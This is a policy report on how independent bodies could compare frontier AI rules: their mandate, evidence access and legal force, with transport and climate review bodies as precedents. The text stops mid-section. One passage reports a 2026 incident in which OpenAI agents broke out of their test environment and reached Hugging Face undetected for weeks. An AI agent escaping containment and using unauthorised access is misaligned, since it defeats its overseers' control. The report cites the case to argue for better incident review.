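# Independent Review Bodies for Frontier AI Rules: Membership, Mandate and Methods of Evaluation

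## The competing rules and the job of reviewing them

An independent review body for frontier AI rules would be a public institution that compares the rules on training and deploying frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and reports which rules work better. Laws usually identify these models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and by the revenue of the developer, the company that trains the model. A rule may be legally binding or a signed promise, and it may cover how developers train, test, release or monitor their models. The review body would advise the rule-maker, meaning the legislature, agency or standards body that can adopt or change a rule, but would not license models or punish companies.

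No body is known to do the whole job of reviewing these rules. The rules are also new. The first US state law on frontier AI safety took effect in January 2026. By December 2026, lawmakers in several places had settled the same practical questions differently, such as how soon a developer must report an incident and how often an outsider must check its work.

### Testing, auditing and rule review

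Testing a model means giving it tasks and measuring what it does. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, works on model testing. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, says CAISI develops evaluation and benchmarking methods for advanced AI, including ways to track how US and foreign models compare.

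Auditing means checking a developer against a requirement. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would require a large developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. This is the published document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor would have access to records, systems and staff, and would report any material departure from the framework along with the developer's reasons. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

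Rule review examines the requirement itself, such as how soon a developer must report a safety incident. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours. Its successor, SB 53, gives them 15 days. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, called the older deadline "aggressive". An auditor can establish that a developer reported on day 14 and so obeyed the law, but even if every developer passes its audit, 15 days may not be a good deadline. Officials might lose their chance to contain the damage in the second week, or reports written within three days might contain too little to act on.

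For the very largest developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a deeper check, in which a licensed assessor judges whether the developer's framework is adequate, not just whether the developer followed it. King compares the difference to grading an essay, where a quick glance shows that the student answered the prompt but judging the argument takes real work. An adequacy assessment is a borderline case of reviewing rules, since a developer's framework is itself a set of voluntary rules. But the assessor examines one company at a time and applies a standard that Congress would set in advance, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor does not judge whether that standard is right or whether the law covers the right companies.

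### The six main rules in December 2026

Four of the six are laws, one is a voluntary pledge and one is a bill.

California's SB 53 came first. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections, according to a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that the law aims to increase transparency and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

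New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit duty starts in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets deadlines in days for these reports.

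The White House pledge goes by two names. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported on an accord in which technology firms promised to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has analysed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. It contains four promises:

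- robust internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team with the power to put those controls into practice
- an external auditor to evaluate both
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and study the auditor's reports

These are very probably the same document, because the parties, the voluntary form and the contents all match. The Cato Institute's analysis does not use the word "accord", so the identification is inferred from those similarities.

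In the table, a dash marks an entry that remains unconfirmed. It does not mean that the rule lacks the duty.

| Rule and status | Who it covers | Safety-framework duty | Incident-reporting deadline | Outside audit | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and models of at least 10²⁶ operations | Publish a framework | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | No duty | None; developers need no kill switch either |
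| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a framework | 72 hours | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers | — | — | Yearly, from 2028 | — |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice (Act in force; Code voluntary) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Write a framework, under the Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm | External testing of models under the Code, with exceptions | The Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
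| White House accord, or Joint Commitment (voluntary, 2026) | Companies that sign | Internal controls and a team to run them | None among the four promises | An auditor of the company's choice | None defined |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, text of July 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Large and very large developers publish a framework and follow it | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; very large ones also need an adequacy report at least every six months | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model |

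The bottom row may change soon. Sponsors led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would widen incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work.

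The largest change concerns state law. Section 9(b) of the July text would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. This was already narrower than the three-year clause in an earlier draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the earlier clause. On 19 November Trahan loosened the restriction further, releasing a section-by-section summary that makes the federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which adds that she has not released the full text.

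None of this is close to becoming law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports eleven bipartisan co-sponsors but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. A bill that has not been enacted lapses when a Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

### Where the rules disagree

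Audit frequency is the clearest example of how the rules differ. California requires no outside audit, while Illinois requires one a year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to undergo a compliance audit every year and an adequacy assessment at least twice a year, because the duties of lower tiers also apply to higher ones. Nobody has shown that going from no checks to one a year, or from one to two, finds more problems.

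The word "audit" also obscures differences in what outsiders examine. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Illinois audits as covering catastrophic risk assessments. The White House auditor checks whether a company has adopted its own controls. Under the EU Code, external evaluators test the model, which is different from auditing the developer. The rules also differ on whether the auditor needs a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to use a licensed assessor, whereas companies in the White House pledge can pick an auditor without a government licence. The Cato Institute considers that freedom an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It also finds that the pledge does not specify which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust".

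Reporting deadlines differ by a factor of five. If a developer discovered a reportable incident on 1 March that put nobody in immediate danger, the report would be due by 4 March under the FRONTIER Act and by 16 March in California. New York's limit matches the federal bill's. The EU Code sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some injuries to health. The federal deadline runs from the moment the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly could report late and still comply.

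Coverage produces odder results, because the money tests measure different things. The FRONTIER Act calls a developer "large" if over the past 36 months it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that has trained a model above the compute threshold, with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in spending, would be large under the federal bill but far below California's revenue line. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and modest AI spending would exceed California's revenue line but not be large under the federal bill. King, who wants Congress to pass the bill, notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and so escape the "very large" tier. On the bill's figures, such a venture would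 also escape the "large" tier, and with it the duty to publish a framework.

The rules differ most on the power to stop a model. California has no such power. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

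Trahan's floor would turn these differences into a legal question. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. Single deadlines seem easy to compare, since three days is shorter than fifteen, but the comparison is hard when a state has a slower deadline and audits more companies, or audits them less often but more deeply. Someone would have to judge which set of rules protects people better overall, and counting the clauses that look strict would be a poor way to do it.

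### Independent verification organizations

The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act are a new kind of institution called independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is a licensed, expert-led outside body that checks whether a developer or an AI system meets set requirements. California passed the first state framework for IVOs, SB 813, in September 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, organizations that want to act as IVOs must be designated by the state's Government Operations Agency by 2028, and to qualify they must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs are workable.

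SB 813 leaves demand for IVOs to the market, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to retain an IVO and give it access to the developer's unredacted records. The IVO would send each report simultaneously to the developer and the Commerce Department, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommended corrections.

An IVO is still the wrong body to judge the rules. Kalkar and colleagues argue that its findings should hold only for a defined system, version and use, and that a new version needs a new assessment. They also want to keep IVOs from deciding which risks deserve regulation, because that power would invite ideological capture. An IVO also has a financial stake in any finding on whether the verification requirement is worth its cost, because the requirement creates the fees it depends on for income. IVO reports would still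 be valuable evidence for another reviewer, who could compare them to see which parts of the safety frameworks fail most often and which corrections developers resist.

The FRONTIER Act provides for some review of its rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the regulations on safety frameworks at least once a year. Every two years the same official would review the compute and money thresholds and publish the conclusion and the reasons for it. This second review could lead only to higher or unchanged thresholds, and King objects that more efficient training may call for lower ones. In both cases the official would be reviewing rules that the official's own office administers. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year from outside the department, but only on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, how independent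 they are from the industry, and what changes in law would protect that independence. None of these reviews would require anyone to compare the results of a federal framework with those of the laws in California or Illinois.

### Mandate, members, methods and measures

A body that did compare the competing rules would need four parts, and the choice between a three-day and a fifteen-day reporting deadline shows what each part is for.

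A review body's legal mandate specifies which rules it compares and which documents it may demand. To evaluate deadlines for reporting incidents, it would need the incident reports themselves. California exempts these reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to such reports to staff with a specific need to know. Without a right of access in its founding law, a review body would see little more than the summaries that agencies and developers chose to publish.

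Membership covers who sits on the body and who appoints and pays them. Nearly everyone with experience of reporting deadlines has a stake in them, from the official who drafted the rule to the developer whose staff must write the report on a weekend.

Methods are the ways the body finds out what a rule does. It might run an incident replay, working out on paper what each deadline would have required in a past incident, and when. It might also compare developers under one law with developers under another. The body would use either method to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different rule or none, because nobody can observe it directly.

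The measures are the quantities the body uses to judge success. The number of reports is a bad measure, since a stricter deadline may produce more reports of the same underlying trouble. The harm itself is a better measure, but there may be none to count. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In a year without such an incident, the three-day and fifteen-day deadlines would score the same on this measure.

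## Mandate and legal powers

A law that creates a review body must specify six things: the question the body answers, the objective it judges rules against, its timetable, its end date, the legal force of its findings and its access to evidence. No AI law is known to cover all six. The best examples to follow come from transport safety, climate policy and the review of ordinary regulations.

### The question and the objective

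A mandate to "review the regulation of frontier AI" is too loose to produce a comparison. A review body needs questions that name the rules, the companies they cover and the result to be measured. For incident reporting, it might ask whether officials who hear of an incident within three days contain the damage more often than officials who hear within fifteen, and how much more the faster reports cost developers. Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) proposes a temporary commission with four questions: what the federal government should do, what developers and deployers are responsible for, how information about risks should flow, and which international alliances are most urgent. Those questions suit a group designing a system of rules from scratch, but they do not cover whether one existing rule works better than another.

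The body should also be free to choose some of its own questions, because a rule-maker that chose them all could leave out its weakest rule. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, has this freedom. According to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, a 1974 law authorized it to conduct special studies of safety problems and to evaluate the effectiveness of government agencies involved in transport safety.

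The objective defines what counts as an improvement. Suppose a three-day deadline brings warnings sooner but takes more staff time and produces thinner reports. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much early warning is worth, and a legislature should make that political choice openly. Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, suggests that an AI regulator might have to consider costs and benefits when it writes rules, under a test stated in a sentence or two. A review body's objective could be just as short, such as "reduce the frequency and severity of serious incidents at a proportionate cost". The body should still publish its findings on each effect separately before it gives an overall verdict. A legislator who cares more about cost, or about keeping small developers in the market, could then reach a different conclusion from the same findings.

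Judging rules by a common objective can be unfair to those written mainly for another purpose. California's legislature wrote SB 53 largely to increase transparency, while the FRONTIER Act aims directly at catastrophic risk. If the body scored both only on incidents prevented, it would fault SB 53 for falling short on something that was not its main purpose. The body could avoid this by reporting separately whether each rule achieves its own stated aim and how it performs on the common objective.

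### The timetable and the end date

The proposed AI bodies would report quickly. Sunstein's commission might report on risks within 90 days of its creation, and Baird's would deliver an initial report in six months. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small independent body to judge what AI companies and their investors say about who controls their systems. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of a deadline and update them every six months.

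These timetables are feasible because all three bodies would mainly gather opinions or read documents. Comparing how rules perform has to wait for incidents and reports. A founding law could therefore require a short annual report on which rules are in force and what evidence has come in, with full comparisons only when there is enough evidence for them. It could also let the body issue a special report after a serious incident, much as the Rosenbacke term sheet provides for emergency statements.

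The body proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, and it would have to say so publicly. This unusual rule is an honest one for a voluntary body, but it also lets the companies end the project by not taking part. A body with statutory access to evidence would not depend on their cooperation, so it could have a fixed end date.

The review body's expiry date should be late enough for the rules to produce results. A body that expired at the end of 2028 would have at most one year of Illinois audits to study, and developers and agencies would have good reason to stall until it expired. An expiry date in the early 2030s, with a legislative vote on renewal, would allow several rounds of evidence and still force lawmakers to consider whether the body had been useful.

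### A ladder of legal force

The findings of four existing bodies vary in force, from recommendations that the government must answer to disapprovals that delay a new regulation. None of these bodies reviews AI rules as its main job.

The NTSB cannot order the Department of Transportation to change a rule, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary 90 days to state in writing whether the Secretary intends to adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. An acceptance must include a proposed timetable, and a refusal must give detailed reasons. The NTSB then publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to send regular updates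 on every open recommendation.

The law also requires the Secretary to send Congress an annual list of the airline recommendations that the department has refused or has not finished carrying out, with reasons for refusals and missed deadlines. A duty to respond to recommendations on AI rules would need a similar follow-up, since a promise to "carry out procedures" can go unfulfilled for years.

The NTSB reports that it has issued over 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 percent of them as "acceptable". Another 1,143 were open on 30 September 2025, and the board closed the remaining 1,700 or so, about a tenth of the total, in some other way. The board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and the figures cover every recipient, including companies, unions and states that have no duty under this section to reply.

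A single regulator's record can be far worse. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), a Trains.com article, cites a journalism center's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

**A government can be required to answer advice in parliament.** The UK's Climate Change Committee advises on carbon budgets, the five-year legal caps on the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, a minister who sets a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommended must publish the reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must lay a response before Parliament by 15 October. Unlike the NTSB's arrangement, this one makes ministers answer to elected members, who can question them.

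Governments set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended, but have been slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In its 2024 progress report, the committee found that credible plans covered only a third of the emissions cuts required for the UK's 2030 target. A rule-maker could similarly accept an AI review body's finding about reporting deadlines but never hire the staff to read the reports. Completed changes should therefore be counted separately from promises when calculating acceptance rates.

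The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the impact assessments that Commission departments write before they propose major laws. These set out the problem, the options and their likely effects. Under the Commission's working rules, a proposal normally needs a positive opinion from the board to go forward, though that opinion can include reservations. After a negative opinion, the department revises its assessment and resubmits it. If the second opinion is also negative, a designated senior member of the Commission can still bring the proposal to the full college of commissioners, who decide whether to proceed.

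The board used this power on the EU AI Act, giving its impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and a positive one in March 2021, after the department had substantially revised it. Negative first opinions are common. In 2016 and 2017, the board gave them to roughly two in five assessments. This rate shows how often the board sends work back, but it is weak evidence of how often the board stops a law.

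The board judges the quality of the analysis and leaves the choice of policy to the commissioners. This division of labour is attractive for AI rules, because a reviewer may have good reason to call the evidence poor without having grounds to prefer a particular deadline. However, the board can only review an assessment that exists, and the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, without a full impact assessment.

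Pennsylvania's Independent Regulatory Review Commission reviews regulations from nearly all the state's agencies before they take effect. Under the state's Regulatory Review Act, it must consider, among other things, whether the agency has legal authority for the rule, what the rule will cost and whether it is clear. The commissioners vote in public. A disapproval suspends the regulation, and the agency can then withdraw it, revise it or insist on it and explain why.

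The commission can delay a regulation on its own, but only elected politicians can block it, although people often describe the commission's power as a veto that the legislature can override. If the disagreement continues, legislative committees have 14 days to propose a resolution against the regulation. Both chambers must then pass it, and either the governor must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the governor's veto. If the resolution fails at any point, the agency may issue the regulation.

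Decisions under such a power tend to depend on legal authority, as one of the commission's cases shows. In 2016 the state's utility regulator tried to limit the electricity that solar panel owners could sell back to the grid to 200 percent of their yearly use. The commission rejected the cap, and the main issue was whether the regulator had the legal authority to set one. A reviewer can settle that legal question before a rule takes effect, but it is much harder to estimate how many solar owners the cap would have deterred.

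All four arrangements also depend on the reviewer and the rule-maker answering to the same legislature. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to respond to a recommendation about the FRONTIER Act, but it could not require the European Commission to respond to one about the Code of Practice. If it tried to compel replies from state officials in California, it would probably face a constitutional challenge. Congress would also find it awkward to bind itself, so if a recommended change needed a new statute, the founding law could realistically guarantee no more than a committee hearing. Companies in the White House accord in effect make the rules for their own internal controls, and they would have to reply only if they had agreed to do so. A national body could still compare foreign, state and voluntary rules, but its formal powers would apply only to its own government.

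### What the body could demand to see

An incident report filed on time might not show whether the developer noticed the problem the day before or had seen signs of it for two months. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN panel's account, describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face. They report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. To judge whether a three-day deadline would have helped, a reviewer would need the May records as well as the July ones, because the federal bill's clock starts only once the developer knows enough to recognise an incident.

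The founding law should name the internal material the body can demand. For incident reporting, this would include system logs with timestamps, staff messages about the event, drafts of the official report and records of who decided whether the event was reportable. For audits, it would include the auditor's full report and the developer's reply. The body would rarely need a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because it does not test models. If the mandate excluded weights, the body would not hold one of the most valuable things a thief could take from it.

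**Compulsory requests.** A review body that relies on voluntary access will have a poor basis for comparing rules, because the companies with the worst records have the most reason to refuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies now grant access to frontier models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Kalkar and colleagues relay reports that developers have restricted what outside evaluators can learn about their models and demanded extremely short turnaround times. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and evidence under the U.S. Code, and a court can enforce the subpoena.

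Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a second model, which is closer in subject matter. It lets approved researchers study the systemic risks of very large online platforms and search engines, and the effects of the companies' measures against those risks. A national regulator first checks, among other things, that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, then sends the company a reasoned request for access. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. A review body could use the same arrangement to let university teams repeat its comparisons as a check on its work.

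**Confidential handling.** Developers will object, often correctly, that their records contain trade secrets and details of unrepaired security flaws. The confidentiality section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, as it stood until 2024, let the NTSB share information related to trade secrets with other federal bodies, with congressional committees responsible for the subject and with courts that protect its confidentiality. The board could also release such information to the public to protect health and safety, but first had to notify the interested party and allow it to comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. Congress amended these provisions in 2024, and they now have the wider heading "Certain Confidential Information".

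The same section requires the board to keep voluntarily provided safety information private if it falls outside an accident or incident investigation and the board finds that publishing it would discourage others from coming forward. In AI, reports of near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) would need similar protection, because an employee whose account of a failed safeguard ends up in a lawsuit is unlikely to report another.

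The rules on cockpit recordings show how a review body can publish a finding, and let the public follow its reasoning, without releasing all the evidence. The NTSB may not release the audio, but it must release the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it publishes most of the other factual reports. It may also refer to the recordings in its recommendations at any time.

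An AI review body could publish its findings, methods and summary figures, give the rule-maker and selected legislators a restricted annex, and keep the underlying records under its own control. Sunstein similarly suggests classified and unclassified versions of his commission's risk report. Rosenbacke and colleagues add two sensible rules for the companies' own records. The existence of a record should never be secret, even if its contents are, and every omission from the public summary should carry a stated reason and a time limit. If a review body followed the same rules, readers could see how much of a comparison rested on evidence they could not inspect.

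The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with access to unreleased models at every frontier laboratory would become one of the world's most attractive targets for espionage. A body that compares rules would hold material that is less dangerous, but a file describing how every major developer's safeguards had failed would still be worth stealing. The body should therefore keep sensitive records only until the review ends.

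**Disputes.** A company that objects to a request should be heard quickly, but should not be able to use the objection to stall. Under Article 40, a platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. This requirement is the best part of the procedure because it prevents the platform from simply refusing. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

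When a company contests a review body's request, somebody outside the dispute, such as a judge with security clearance, should make the final decision. Otherwise, the body would decide how far its own powers reached. The body should also publish how many requests each company contested and how the disputes ended.

The founding law should state that "insufficient evidence" is a valid finding. Without that clause, a body with a reporting deadline will feel pressure to rank rules even when the evidence does not show which works better. Measuring the effect of safety work is hard even in transport, where accidents are much more common than serious AI incidents. In the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, writes that the board measures its success "in what does not occur", which makes its full impact hard to quantify.

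When the body cannot reach a conclusion for lack of evidence, it should have to state what evidence is missing, who holds it and what result would change its mind, because simply admitting that it does not know would be of little use to a rule-maker. If the evidence does not exist, the body can recommend that the rule-maker start collecting it. If a developer has withheld the evidence, the body should name that developer in its report, since developers could otherwise protect rules they liked by withholding data.

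The effect of a finding of "insufficient evidence" depends on the body's legal powers. If the body can only recommend, the finding leaves the current rule in place and the only loss is time. If new rules need the body's approval, the same finding could block a precaution against a harm that has not happened yet. The law would have to specify in advance whether uncertainty counts for or against a rule.

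### Which proposals would compare rules

The AI institutions proposed recently sound alike but would do different jobs. Sunstein proposes a regulatory commission that would write rules, impose civil penalties, gather facts and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should also license companies. The commission would have good access to evidence, including reports it could require from AI companies and information from its counterparts abroad, but any comparison it made would be between options for its own rules. Sunstein also doubts that Congress can constitutionally make the commission independent of the president, which would affect who could remove its members.

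Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a body that would test models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that passing could later become a condition of release in the US market. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in the same article that international standards bodies have worked because breaking their standards carried real penalties.

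The Council on Foreign Relations recommends splitting that plan into three separately funded functions: writing safety specifications, building the testing tools and evaluating models. Checking whether the specifications reduce harm would be a fourth function, and the people who wrote them should not do it.

Baird's commission comes closer to reviewing rules, since it would have to compare different ways of organising oversight on paper. But it would do this mainly to help Congress write a first law, and she does not give it a continuing duty to examine results. The Rosenbacke body would last longer but would judge organisations rather than rules. A company's answer would pass only if it contained a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that somebody had used or tested or an admission that nobody had. The body would publish the company's reply unchanged beside its judgement, and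 a body that reviews rules could do the same for rule-makers.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change. By August 2028, the Commission must assess whether the AI Office, its department that supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole. The article also requires it to pay attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, the state of technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. This information is useful for understanding how the law operates, but it does not provide a comparison with California's or New York's rules, and the Commission would be evaluating a law that it proposed and helps to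 enforce.

Two American states have narrower duties, both concerning independent verification organizations. Under HB 797, Virginia's commission is studying a type of rule before the state adopts it, while Connecticut's pilot, under HB 5222, tries one out using risk standards that the state sets. If Connecticut recorded what its assessors found that developers had missed, Virginia's commission would have evidence to work with, not just predictions. Neither law, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, requires the states to share such findings.

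| Proposal or law | Main job | Force of its findings | Would it compare rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Write and enforce AI rules | Binding rules, penalties and emergency orders | Only options for its own rules |
| Hassabis's standards body | Test models before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US release | No |
| Baird's congressional commission | Advise Congress on what system to build | Advice | Yes, on paper, mainly before Congress acts |
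| Rosenbacke and colleagues' body | Judge organisations' answers about who holds control | Published judgement | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Review the Act | Reports to the European Parliament and Council | It reviews one law, without comparing it with others |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study whether verification organizations would help | Advice to the state | Partly: one possible mechanism, before adoption |
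| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot verification organizations | Findings about AI systems | No, though it could supply evidence |

The nearest working example comes from outside AI. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The Senate and House later produced rival safety bills, the ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act, and the NTSB published a table comparing both with its own recommendations. The NTSB recommended equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft in all five categories of airspace listed. On the board's reading, ROTOR would require it in all five and ALERT in none. According to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, simulations showed that the equipment could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision.

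A review body for AI could produce a table like that for the FRONTIER Act and competing bills within weeks. But the NTSB compared the bills with a remedy it had chosen after its investigation established how the accident happened. For most AI rules, nobody has yet done a comparable investigation or chosen a remedy.

### The ignored adviser and the second regulator

The obvious objection to an advisory body is that governments will ignore it. The response to the collision near Washington is recent evidence for this. Six months after the NTSB issued 50 recommendations, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, insisted that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such accident and pressed for action on those still open. At about the same time, the NTSB was urging Congress to reconcile the two bills after its August break. A report on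 the merits of reporting deadlines may also fail to produce quick agreement, since 67 deaths and a completed investigation have not.

The board's record is more mixed than the objection suggests. According to its annual report, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately on the urgent recommendations it issued in March 2025, less than two months after the collision. Recommendations can also work more slowly, through legislation. In October 2021 crude oil leaked from an underwater pipeline off California that ships' anchors had struck that January. The NTSB issued recommendations in 2024, and in December 2025, more than four years after the leak, legislators put provisions answering them into the Coast Guard's reauthorization act.

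An adviser can have a low acceptance rate without having failed, because some recommendations are wrong or too expensive, and a regulator that gives good reasons for refusing them is doing its job. A body could also raise its rate by recommending only what agencies already planned to do. A more useful test is whether the regulator gives reasons for its refusals that outsiders can check. The railroad figure is less troubling if the agency published 76 careful explanations than if it simply did nothing.

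The usual remedy, making the findings binding, would turn the body into a second regulator and leave the country without an independent reviewer. If the body could order a three-day deadline, for example, developers would lobby it as they now lobby legislators, and courts would hear challenges to its orders. Two years later, the same body would have to report on whether three days had been a good choice, with its own reputation at stake.

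The history of the NTSB supports keeping review separate from regulation. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, then made it independent through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. In the Act, Congress found that the board's work required continual assessment of other agencies' practices and regulations, that its conclusions might embarrass those agencies, and that no federal body could do this work properly unless it was wholly separate from them. The one exception to this separation is that the board also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties and licensing decisions. It can overrule the regulator in those individual cases, but it does not write the rules.

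A review body that can publish opinions but not stop proposals can also have some influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who give opinions on proposed laws before parliament votes. The government can disregard an opinion, but it has to do so in public. They prefer this model for judging explanations, but in the same paper they argue that supervisors inside AI companies should have the power to halt training runs to stop dangerous actions.

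The arrangement in the UK's climate law looks like the best starting point for frontier AI rules. The responsible minister or secretary would have a fixed number of days to accept each recommendation or refuse it with reasons, and would send the response to the legislature. The review body would keep a public list of accepted recommendations and mark each one complete only when the change had taken effect. This would give the body more influence than if the government could ignore its reports, while leaving decisions to the government.

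The body could also have a limited version of the European board's power. Before a rule-maker weakened or repealed a safety rule, it would need the body's opinion that the supporting analysis was adequate. The opinion would cover only the analysis, so the rule-maker could still decide that a weaker rule was worth the risk. Emergencies would have to be exempt, with a full review afterwards, and the law should define them narrowly because an agency in a hurry will be tempted to use the exemption. A power to block new rules would be hard to justify while there is so little evidence. Many first comparisons may end in "insufficient evidence", and a body with a veto would then be blocking rules because it did not know whether they worked.

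## Members, appointment and funding

A review body for frontier AI rules needs several kinds of expertise, and the people with the scarcest kind usually have ties to the companies the rules govern. The founding law has to address those ties and stop politicians and funders from picking members who will reach the conclusions they want.

### The skills the work needs

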